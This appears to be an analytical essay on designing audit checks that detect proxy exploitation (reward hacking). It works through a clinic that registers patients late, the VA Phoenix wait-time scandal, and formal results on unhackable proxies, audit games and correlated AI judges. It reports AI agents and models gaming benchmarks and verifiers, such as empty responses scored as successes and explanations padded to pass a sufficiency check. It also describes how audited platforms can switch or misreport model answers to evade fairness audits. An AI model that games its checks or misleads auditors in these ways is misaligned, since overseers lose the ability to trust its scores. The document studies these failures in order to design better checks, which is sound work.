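# Simplicity versus gameability in the design of audit diagnostics

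## What audit diagnostics are and why simplicity matters

An audit diagnostic is a check that an auditor runs on a trained decision policy to see whether it earns its score by doing its job or by exploiting flaws in how the job is measured. A decision policy is any rule that turns a situation into an action, such as giving a patient a particular appointment. Machine learning produces such policies by searching for behaviour that scores well. The optimiser that does the searching may be a training algorithm, a developer choosing among versions or a policy that plans ahead.

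The true objective is what the people who commission a policy want it to achieve. They can rarely measure this directly, so they train or choose the policy using a measurable substitute, the proxy. Proxy exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the proxy score without serving the true objective, or while harming it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the true objective as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), for an output y in a situation x. The proxy gap is r\* − r̃, and exploitation begins when optimisation moves a policy towards outputs for which r̃ is high while r\* gets worse. Some formal work reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases in which true performance strictly falls. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also counts cases in which the score improves but the outcome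 does not. This wider definition suits auditors, who would want to know about a policy that improves only its own score.

### A clinic that registers patients late

Suppose a clinic uses a learned policy to schedule appointments. The true objective is for patients to see a doctor soon after they ask. The proxy is the average recorded wait, which is counted only from when the policy enters a request in the register. Each patient has three dates: the request (r), the registration (e) and the visit (v).

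v − r = (e − r) + (v − e)

The left side is the patient's actual wait. The last term is the recorded wait, the only part that affects the score. The policy chooses e, so each day it delays registering a request moves one day from the scored term to the unscored one. Policies that register requests late score higher, so training favours them even if nobody designed the behaviour.

Suppose the clinic receives ten new requests a day, sees ten new patients a day in order of request, and has 400 people waiting, so everyone waits 40 days. If the clinic registers requests on arrival, it records a wait of 40 days. If it instead registers each request two days before the visit, it records a wait of two days, even though no patient sees a doctor any sooner.

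Researchers who build learned scheduling policies also train them on proxies. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a booking policy partly on predicted attendance, because actual attendance is known only on the day of the appointment, and then evaluates the policy on actual attendance. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) penalises a policy for the number of patients waiting at each step but reports results in weighted minutes of waiting. This is normal practice, and it leaves a gap between what training rewards and what a clinic wants.

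Late registration has a human precedent. At the Phoenix hospital system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a new patient's recorded wait began when a scheduler created the appointment or put the patient on an electronic wait list. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) reports that 28 of 55 staff asked had printed out appointment requests or received such printouts, and that staff kept them in desks for days or weeks before the recorded wait began. One scheduler collected them for two to three months. Physicians' performance pay and the director's rating, which brought a raise and a bonus, depended partly on access measures. The director reported that 50 per cent of new patients got an appointment within 14 days. The auditors counted from the earliest sign that a patient wanted care and estimated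 that the figure for the same month was about 16 per cent.

An auditor needs some evidence besides the proxy, because the reported figure alone cannot reveal gaming. Writing about hospital targets in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood argue that when an organisation reports a target as met, neither government nor the public can tell real success from gaming. In *What's measured is what matters*, they trace the problem to synecdoche, or letting a part stand for the whole.

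### Three simple checks

A simple check is one that an auditor can state in a sentence or two, recompute from records and explain when it fails. Auditors commonly use three such checks. They compare the policy with a trivial one, compare the proxy with a measure that the policy was not rewarded for improving, and make a change to the input that should not affect the score. The results for the imaginary clinic, in days, are as follows.

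| Policy | Recorded wait | Wait from request to visit | Recorded wait if software registers every request on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers on arrival | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Registers on a random day between request and visit | about 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Registers two days before the visit | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Does nothing | no entries | no visits | no visits |

The trivial policies reveal a fault in the measure before anyone looks at the learned policy. Choosing registration days at random gives a recorded wait half that of the honest policy. The do-nothing policy registers nobody, so it records no long waits, and a careless report would show that as a perfect record. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found the same fault in τ-bench, a test of AI agents that deal with customers. Its airline section includes deliberately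 impossible tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring counted an empty response to them as a success. An agent that returned only empty responses succeeded on 38 per cent of tasks, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o at 35 per cent.

Benchmark designers now routinely run this comparison. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a do-nothing agent succeeds on 0 of 397 tasks, and in *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment-banking tasks, it scores zero because it delivers no files. A zero rules out only one fault, that an agent can score well by doing nothing. If the clinic gave an empty register the worst possible score, late registration would still be rewarded as much as before. An auditor who checked only whether the learned policy beats chance would also pass it, because it scores two days against twenty for chance.

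A second, more direct check comes from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which advises developers to plot measures of the real task that play no part in the reward. For the clinic, these could be the wait from request to visit or the number of people who have asked for an appointment and not yet had one. The late-registering policy has 20 people on its register and is holding requests from 380 more. For a sample of 226 new patients at Phoenix, the hospital's data gave an average wait of 24 days, while the VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), put it at 115 days.

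However, the second measure must not share the proxy's flaw. The share of registered patients who wait more than 14 days would look excellent in the clinic, because its clock starts just as late. Past agreement between the two measures is also weak evidence that they will keep agreeing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a reward and a task measure can correlate well in normal conditions and diverge under stress. When the clinic has free slots, hardly anyone waits on either measure, and the policy gains almost nothing by holding requests back. The measures diverge when demand exceeds supply, which is when patients most need an accurate figure.

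For the remaining check, the auditor has software register every request on arrival and changes nothing else. A policy that already registered requests promptly keeps its score, while the late-registering policy's score rises from 2 days to 40. Phoenix schedulers made a similar change to real appointment records. Eleven told the VA Office of Inspector General that they had "fixed" appointments with long waits, or had instructions to do so, by rebooking the same date and time with a later "desired date". This shortened the reported wait, sometimes to zero, without changing when the visit took place. If a measure changes when no visit has been rescheduled, it is measuring something other than waiting.

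Such a change has to target the suspected flaw. Swapping the patients' surnames would leave every score in the table unchanged and reveal nothing. Zhu and colleagues give a programming example. The function relu(x) returns zero for every negative number, so testing an implementation on negative inputs cannot expose a program that always returns zero.

### What simplicity buys and what it costs

The recomputation at Phoenix needed two dates for each patient, so someone with access to the records could repeat it and someone without statistical training could follow it. A program analyst at the hospital had made the argument by email in July 2013, objecting that appointments might be 14 days out but veterans waited 6 to 20 weeks for staff to create them. Such a finding is also easy to defend to people who don't want to hear it. The department withdrew the director's raise and bonus during the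 review, and after the interim report the acting secretary removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

Auditors can also audit a simple check. The VA Office of Inspector General noted that at least a quarter of the 226 patients had received some care at Phoenix while they waited, for instance in the emergency room, so 115 days of waiting for primary care did not always mean 115 days without a doctor. The samples in the final report covered only completed appointments, which left out people who were still waiting. Readers can argue about how much either point matters because they can see how the check is defined. In one of the richer methods that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers train a second neural network on the internal representations of a reward model (the network that scores a policy's outputs) to separate genuine quality from exploitation. This method may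 well detect things that a comparison of dates could not, but an auditor who receives an alarm from it must first establish whether the second network is any good.

Recomputation depends on records that the policy cannot alter. Phoenix staff destroyed the printouts once they had entered the names, and the auditors could not reconstruct those patients' waits. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve scientific prediction models, guards against the equivalent problem. The agent working on the model cannot access the held-out test data, and a separate agent computes the score with a standard program instead of the first agent's code.

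A simple check may be easy to game. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives an example in which a language model writes a few sentences for an audit log to explain a decision, and a simple check tests whether the features it cites are sufficient to produce that decision. A model trained on this check learned to cite all eight features. Together they are trivially sufficient, so the explanation scored a perfect 1.00, while an exact verifier gave it 0.55. An even simpler check, whether the text contained the word for the decision, gave full marks to every explanation in its group.

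Human organisations find such tricks too. Phoenix for a time judged its clinics by the third-next available appointment, a common private-sector measure of access that skips the first two openings because cancellations may have created them. According to a scheduler, nurses and providers gave instructions to cancel appointments to keep this figure within its seven-day goal. A count of outstanding requests can also improve without patients receiving care. When the urology service was short of staff, the hospital closed 344 pending referrals without first working out how the patients would get care. It did so to relieve the staff, but the closures would have lowered any such count.

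Wang and colleagues explain that this keeps happening because an evaluator compresses many features of behaviour into one score. Quite different behaviours end up with the same score, so a pass rules out only the behaviours that would have failed. A check's gameability is how easily an optimiser can pass it while the exploitation continues. Simpler checks are not necessarily more gameable, because control over the records can matter as much as the complexity of the formula. For example, the wait from request to visit is a very simple measure, but late registration no longer shortens it if the telephone system records the request date where the policy cannot change it.

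### Four levels of exposure

The model that cited all eight features had trained on the check it defeated, so the check's simplicity explains only part of the result. Exposure, meaning how much a check's results influence the policy, explains the rest.

A check is most exposed to gaming when it is part of the training reward. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a weak verifier passes or fails a model's answers to programming problems, a stronger verifier audits a limited number of the passes, and penalties from those audits feed back into training. The clinic would do the same if it deducted points for every request the policy held back.

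Developers can instead use a check to choose which version to release. The clinic might train twenty policies on recorded waits alone and release the one with the smallest backlog. None of the twenty was rewarded for a small backlog, but if one happens to lose requests in places the count doesn't cover, the clinic will be more likely to choose it.

Developers may also see the results and adjust their methods. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (2026), an AI agent acts as the developer of a decision policy stored as a table of target actions. It reads a report on where the policy overuses or underuses certain actions compared with a benchmark policy, then proposes a patch. This influence is easy to overlook. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists analysts' repeated decisions among the ways a test set leaks into training, and notes that even an aggregate score carries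 information if it keeps affecting what people select or when they stop.

At the lowest level, the check stays hidden until the end. The table-editing study scores its chosen policies on 5,000 episodes whose outcomes it uses only once, after selection. *BankerToolBench* holds back a set of private tasks to see whether models have overfitted to the public ones. It also plans to use those tasks in later updates of the benchmark, and any task made public can no longer serve as a hidden check.

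A held-out diagnostic is a check whose results do not train the policy, though they may still guide selection or development. A sealed diagnostic is a held-out one that plays no part in either before the final audit, and only its result keeps the plain statistical meaning of a test on unseen data. Training on some other signal can still weaken a held-out diagnostic, an effect called spillover. For example, if the clinic penalises long-held requests, the policy might learn to tell patients to ring back later, so that no request exists until a slot is free. The wait from request to visit would then look short, although nobody trained on it. Secrecy also cannot repair a bad measure, which is why *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* separates new inputs from new evaluators. A sealed set of next year's patients, timed by the same late-starting clock, would again give the late-registering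 policy a top score.

An auditor choosing a check therefore needs evidence on whether a richer check resists exploitation well enough, compared with a simple one, to make up for being harder to verify. The auditor also needs evidence on whether a check kept out of the training loop can still reveal exploitation, since selection, developers' habits and spillover can all affect a check that was never part of the reward.

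## Theory: what a limited check can rule out

Every check divides the possible policies into those that pass and those that fail. An optimiser that has to pass the check selects the passing policy with the highest proxy score. The check therefore protects the true objective only if that policy is a good one, regardless of how many bad policies fail.

Suppose an optimiser can reach four policies. One is honest, and the other three exploit the proxy in different ways.

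| Policy | Proxy score | True score | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit B | 90 | 40 | Check 1 |
| Exploit C | 88 | 45 | Check 2 |
| Exploit D | 80 | 50 | Check 3 |
| Honest | 70 | 70 | None |

With no check, the optimiser picks B, which has a true score of 40. Check 1 removes B, so the optimiser picks C (45). With checks 1 and 2 it picks D (50), and only with all three does it pick the honest policy (70). Check 3 adds most of the gain, but it is useless on its own because the optimiser would still pick B. A developer who tested each check separately would keep check 1 and discard the other two.

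Suppose a weaker optimiser finds only B and the honest policy. Check 1 removes B and the honest policy wins, so check 1 looks sufficient. Repeating the trial with the same optimiser would give the same result. A stronger optimiser that also finds C would pass check 1 with a true score of 45.

An evaluator's error may be rare in a base model's behaviour but become common once training or selection has favoured it, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* calls amplification. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a suggestive comparison from one family of models. On a tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. If runs are independent, an auditor who read 50 of them would have a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one exploit at the lower rate and would almost certainly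 see one at the higher rate.

### Proxies that no optimiser can exploit

A proxy that nobody could exploit would make these checks unnecessary. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a proxy would have to satisfy. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, on a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

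J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the total reward a policy earns on average. If the proxy reverses no pair of policies in the set, it is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true score. Ties do not count as reversals. In the table above, the proxy reverses all six pairs of policies.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Any policy with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which offsets any point lost by not cleaning the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

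Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on average one day in five, earns an average of 0.2 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case when there are finitely many states and actions and rewards depend only on the current state and action. If the set of policies includes some policy and all sufficiently small variations of it, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy in the set the same score or rank them all exactly as the true reward does.

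The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. Take one policy that is best on both measures and another that is worst on both, and follow the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both scores rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest. Any other policy therefore matches one of these mixtures on the proxy and one on the true reward. Suppose it matches the 30 per cent mixture on the proxy and the 60 per cent mixture on the true reward. The 45 per cent mixture then beats it on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, which is a reversal. There are no reversals only if the two percentages agree for every policy, which means that the two measures rank all policies identically.

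Policies that choose afresh at each step need a different proof, based on how often a policy takes each action in each state (its visit counts). A policy's score is its visit counts weighted by the rewards, so each reward function has a direction in which scores rise. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in visit counts raises one score and lowers the other. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score does not rule this out, because such a change is still possible within that set.

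Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, a condition the original proof used without stating. The proof gradually changes the true reward until it is about to reverse the ranking of two policies. At that point the two must tie, and a proxy that ties them no longer distinguishes between them but does not reverse any ranking.

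Checks help in the same way, by shortening the list. Software that registers every clinic request on arrival also shortens it, by making late registration impossible. But the theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists for each list, so the proxy a clinic already uses may still be hackable.

The definition is also strict, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no optimiser would ever come across it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition based on a reference policy, such as current practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the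 reference policy on the true reward. An auditor should know which definition is in use. Under the second definition, if current practice had a true score of 42 in the table, picking exploit B would count as hacking but picking exploit C, which scores 45, would not, even though an honest policy could have scored 70.

A pass rate can rise while the share of correct answers falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses models trained on a pass-or-fail verifier, splits accepted answers into correct ones and hacked ones. Suppose acceptance rises from 50 to 80 per cent while the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Correct answers then increase from 45 to 56 per cent of the total. If acceptance then reaches 90 per cent and the hacked share 45 per cent, correct answers fall to just under 50 per cent. The pass rate rises in both stages, but only the second is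 hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because correct answers fall.

### When clever questions are no better than random ones

An outside auditor usually has no list of possible policies and can only give the model cases and record its answers. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) investigated whether choosing the cases cleverly makes up for this. They consider an online platform whose model makes yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. The auditor measures demographic parity, the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions. The auditor knows what type of model the platform uses and which group each person belongs to, and can choose each case based on earlier answers.

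The platform answers honestly during the audit. Afterwards it may switch to any other model of the declared type that gives the same answers to the cases already asked about. (If it changed one of those answers, the auditor could expose the switch by asking again.) The audit's weakness is therefore the largest difference in parity between two models that both fit every recorded answer. If the model type is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, Godinot and colleagues prove that this difference is

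2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 0 audited)

The possible difference in parity is at most 2, because parity runs from −1 to 1. Auditing 10 per cent of each group reduces it to 1.8. Which people are audited within each group does not matter, because an answer about one person gives no information about anyone else. A random sample with the same group shares therefore does as well as the best strategy.

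Few real models can produce every pattern. Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any answers on a limited sample while staying accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. They also simulate a toy model that memorises answers about some of 1,000 people. When the audit covers 100 people, choosing the best possible cases works no better than choosing at random once the model can memorise more than about 700 answers.

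Their experiments used three tabular datasets: exam results for 395 students, reoffending records for 6,172 defendants, and incomes for 22,268 adults. They tried 500 settings across four types of model, from linear models to gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees), and audited a random 10 per cent of each dataset. Models that were better at fitting random labels left the platform more room to change, close to the maximum of 2 on the student and income data. The effect was smaller on the reoffending data, where no model fitted random labels well.

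On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best were fairly inflexible, so an honest platform would probably be easy to audit. A dishonest platform could switch to the setting that was hardest to audit, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point except for decision trees and linear models on the small student dataset.

Against a flexible model, an elaborate audit strategy, which may involve training many copies of the model to choose the next case, does no better than a random sample, which is easy to explain and repeat. However, the two methods perform equally because both are weak. The theorem also concerns what a platform can do after the audit. A random sample of a few hundred people can still give a good estimate of parity for the model now running, and an auditor who could confirm that the same model stays in use would remove the problem. Godinot and colleagues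 conclude that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a platform can still widen the gap between two groups' approval rates when the auditor has a fixed budget. If the platform could widen the gap by flipping N people's decisions, and the auditor checks B people, the platform can still widen it by at least (N − B)/s, where s is the size of the larger group. For example, if two groups of 500 each have a 50 per cent approval rate, the platform could flip the 250 refusals in one group and the 250 approvals in the other, so N is 500. After 100 checks, it can still open a gap of 80 percentage points.

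In their experiments, audits that concentrated on people near the model's decision boundary left less room for manipulation than random audits, especially with neural networks. This is compatible with the theorem, because their models could not produce every pattern of answers. Their auditor also ranked people by the model's confidence or by distance from the boundary, which yes-or-no answers do not reveal, so this extra access to the model may explain much of the gain.

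### What the auditor already knows

A platform may also lie during the audit, and a few lies can hide most of a gap. If the smaller group in an audit has 200 members, each false answer about a member moves the measured gap by half a percentage point, so 20 false answers can turn a 15-point gap into a 5-point one. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that verification queries expose such lies. In the most favourable case, where verifying a false answer always exposes it, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − m/n)^k, where m of the n answers are false and the auditor verifies k answers. With 20 false answers in 1,000, the auditor then has a 64 per cent chance of exposing the platform by verifying 50 answers, and a 95 per cent chance by verifying 150.

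Auditors can also compare the platform's answers with facts they have gathered themselves. In Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues' *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor holds a set of labelled cases, such as posts that a moderation system ought to allow. To pass, the platform's answers must look fair and agree reasonably well with the labels. If the platform knows what the auditor expects, it can always find answers that do both. Keeping the labels private lets the auditor detect some manipulation, but only if the labels show a gap between the groups being compared. If they show no gap, doctoring the answers to look fair moves them closer to the labels, so the test cannot detect the manipulation.

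Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities, using ordinary tools for repairing unfair models to deceive the auditor. Platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap a platform could hide shrank to nothing when the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, but some of it always remained in the other tasks. Good models make few mistakes about smiles, so the auditor can set a tight limit on errors. On tasks where even good models are often wrong, a platform can pass off false answers as ordinary mistakes.

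The clinic's auditor could keep a private list of request dates obtained directly from patients. Comparing those dates with the register is a simple check, and the auditor can set a tight limit on mismatches because an honestly kept register should contain very few errors.

### Whether complexity buys resistance

A more complex check can do better than a simple one. For example, a single check that combined checks 1, 2 and 3 would leave only the honest policy. It would do better because it covers more exploits, but making a check more complex does not always increase its coverage.

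Building up coverage piece by piece can also lead an agent to neglect whatever is not yet measured. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, when the evaluation measures only some of them. They adapt a result about employees by the economists Holmström and Milgrom to prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions. Suppose three dimensions matter equally, the evaluation rewards two of them, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the true objective. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 44 per cent of its effort on each measured dimension and 11 per cent on the unmeasured one, when a third on each would be best.

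Wang and Huang add that an agent with several tools can make mistakes in combining them as well as in using each one. If every pair of tools matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 20 create at least 210. This is a good argument against checking every step separately, but a weaker one against measuring the outcome. A delay at any step lengthens the wait from request to visit, so one simple measure can cover many dimensions.

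Much of the complexity in real checks comes from parameters estimated from data, and an optimiser can exploit the errors in those estimates. For example, an auditor might train a model of the clinic and simulate how patients would fare under each policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on any set of policies with room for small variations, such a model will reverse the true ranking of some pair unless it ranks all policies correctly or cannot tell any of them apart. A finite list of policies guarantees that a safe imperfect reward function exists, but not that a safe imperfect model does. The paper also derives a time horizon within which any reversal stays small, so short simulations are safer than long ones.

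Another common elaboration is to average the scores of several learned evaluators. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse an optimiser that generates K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If each evaluator's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between evaluators is ρ, the average of J evaluators has an error variance of

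σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging four evaluators with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a quarter. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.625 of its original value, and no number of evaluators can bring it below half. The optimiser exploits the remaining error. Apart from a constant offset, the score of the winner among K answers overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v reflects that error. This bound grows slowly, doubling as K goes from 32 to a million. But it assumes that the errors stay well behaved during the search, and Afrin and Shihab do not extend it to training in which the policy and the evaluators keep adapting to each other.

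Agreement among the evaluators does not guarantee that their scores are accurate. If they all overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are identical to those of an answer that really is better. Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing calculated from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so the auditor needs outside evidence of quality.

They also tested six ways of combining evaluators on 120 mathematics problems, with five evaluators and 32 candidate answers per problem. A plain average picked a correct answer to 12 problems, the best single evaluator to 9, and the best of the more complex weighting schemes to 13. The model generating the answers was right only 3 per cent of the time, so these differences could easily be chance. Averaging clearly reduced the overstatement of scores, but the more complex schemes had no clear advantage over a plain average.

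### Whether several simple checks add up

Several simple checks are easier to verify than one elaborate one, but their combined strength depends on whether they fail together. Safety engineers treat this as the problem of common causes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, considers two protective barriers with independent failure probabilities q₁ and q₂, and a probability q_c that a single cause defeats both. The chance that both fail is

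q_c + (1 − q_c) × q₁ × q₂

If two barriers each fail once in 100 times, independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Adding a common cause that disables both once in 1,000 times makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

An optimiser makes this worse because it can keep trying. If it tries 1,000 exploits against two checks with these failure rates, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 per cent if the checks fail independently and 67 per cent with the common cause. A third check of the same quality would cut the 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent if it were fully independent. If it shared the common cause, it would cut the 67 per cent only to 63 per cent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same concern that layered protections for AI systems give no more protection than a single technique if they all fail under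 the same conditions.

Writing programs separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-interception program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with AI agents. When 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, at least two failed together on 429 of them, against about 115 expected under independence. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification given to every agent.

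Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of inputs that caused a failure from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures at all. An auditor should be careful about borrowing this result, however, because Ron and colleagues drew their inputs at random. The reduction is a large gain against random inputs, but an optimiser that can find one of the remaining failures can use it every time.

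AI judges seem to be even less independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the panel was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8 per cent), whereas a panel of independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By the same variance formula that Afrin and Shihab use, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more like them could not raise that number above 2.6. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent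 judges.

The exact figures may not carry over to other tasks, because the models were from 2024 and 2025 and people often disagree about the items used. Progress in AI may not remove the problem, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

The clinic's auditor should therefore draw checks from different records. The average recorded wait, the number of people on the register and the share waiting more than 14 days all omit requests that never enter the register. A telephone log is a separate record, but it may show no request from a patient whom the clinic told to ring back later. An interviewer who asked a random sample of patients when they first tried to get an appointment would still find the delay.

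## Theory: announcing, hiding and randomising checks

An auditor who interviews patients about their waits cannot reach all of them, and may not need to. If the clinic knows that some interviews will take place and stands to lose from a bad result, the prospect alone may keep the register honest. Economists and computer scientists model this as an audit game. The auditor decides how often to inspect and how heavily to punish, and the other side then decides whether to cheat. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, take the case of a hospital that checks whether its staff have looked at health records without good reason. If cheating gains g, discovery costs L and the chance of discovery is p, cheating pays on average when

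g > p × L

Suppose the clinic gains 10 by entering a false request date and loses 50 if the auditor finds it, counting the fine and the gain it has to give back. Cheating loses money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 20 per cent, so if the auditor catches every false date in the records it reads, it can leave nearly four-fifths of them unread.

The chance of discovery is the chance of inspection multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds the fault, so a simple check can deter cheating better than a thorough one if it covers more records. Suppose the auditor has 500 hours for 1,000 records. Comparing the register with the telephone log takes an hour per record and exposes 60 per cent of false dates, while a full investigation takes ten hours and exposes 95 per cent. The auditor can compare dates for half the records, which gives a false date a 30 per cent chance of discovery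 and an expected penalty of 15, more than the clinic's gain from cheating. Full investigations would cover only 5 per cent of the records, reducing the chance of discovery to 4.75 per cent and the expected penalty to about 2.4, so the clinic would carry on cheating.

The simple check is better only if the clinic cannot tell which false dates it misses. If the telephone log omits requests that patients make in person, the clinic can falsify only the dates of those requests, and comparing more records with the log will not expose them. Choosing records at random hides which ones the auditor will read, but the check still cannot detect false dates for requests missing from the log.

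### How much inspection is enough

In practice, the gain from cheating is what someone saves by not doing the job properly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a lender that scores applicants and can also verify their claims. In its example, a rejected applicant can reach the required score by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by inflating a statement of assets, at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs the applicant a further 2. Faking saves 0.4, so the lender must detect at least 20 per cent of fakes to deter it. At a detection rate of 5 per cent, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40 per cent, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

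The asset statement is the same in both cases, so its gameability depends partly on how the lender verifies it. It also depends on how burdensome it is to be honest. If the credential cost 0.4 instead of 0.6, a detection rate of 10 per cent would be enough. A clinic with more doctors would also need less auditing, because it would gain less by hiding its waiting times.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's main theorem extends this reasoning to the design of the score. The scoring rule affects the audit problem only through how much applicants save by faking, so a designer can work out those savings first and then allocate inspections. The theorem assumes that costs rise in proportion to effort and that the chance of detection depends on which claims an applicant fakes, not on how far each claim is from the truth.

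More inspection is not always better, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. Suppose an audit that would catch 20 per cent of fakes wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest applicants. If a 20 per cent chance of being caught already deters every faker, doubling the audit's intensity would wrongly flag 4 per cent of honest applicants and deter no one else. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that honest applicants eventually stop applying as inspection increases. They also show that when people differ in how much they have to lose, the best uniform audit usually tolerates some cheating by those with least to lose. An auditor who finds a little gaming therefore cannot conclude that the inspection rate was wrong.

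Frequent inspections with mild penalties can deter as much as rare inspections with severe ones. A firm that bears none of the harm from false accusations prefers severe penalties, because inspections cost it money. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a planner who counts this harm would inspect more and punish less.

An auditor should also set the inspection rate slightly above the threshold. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves. The agency commits to an inspection rate for each kind of claim, and the model assumes that applicants then settle on the stable pattern of behaviour that is worst for the agency. In one example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2. Falsely claiming the higher payment gains 1 and risks a penalty of 4, so the threshold is an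 inspection rate of 25 per cent. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the agency's payoff is close to 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 25 per cent, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and if they all lie the payoff is 0.25.

A fixed budget adds another danger, because each false claim lowers the chance that the others will be audited. Suppose the agency can afford 20 audits per 100 applicants. If everyone is honest, 50 people claim the higher payment and the agency can audit 40 per cent of them, which is enough to make lying unprofitable. If all 100 claim it, the agency can audit only 20 per cent, and lying becomes profitable. Das and colleagues prove that whenever the budget is this small (here, 25 audits or fewer), universal lying can sustain itself however the agency allocates its audits.

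When the agency instead pays for each audit and has no cap, adjusting audit rates after seeing the claims has no advantage over announcing fixed rates. This holds if penalties rise no more than proportionally with payments and no single applicant can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims. The agency can then choose the plan that is easier to explain and verify.

### Hiding which cases the auditor will inspect

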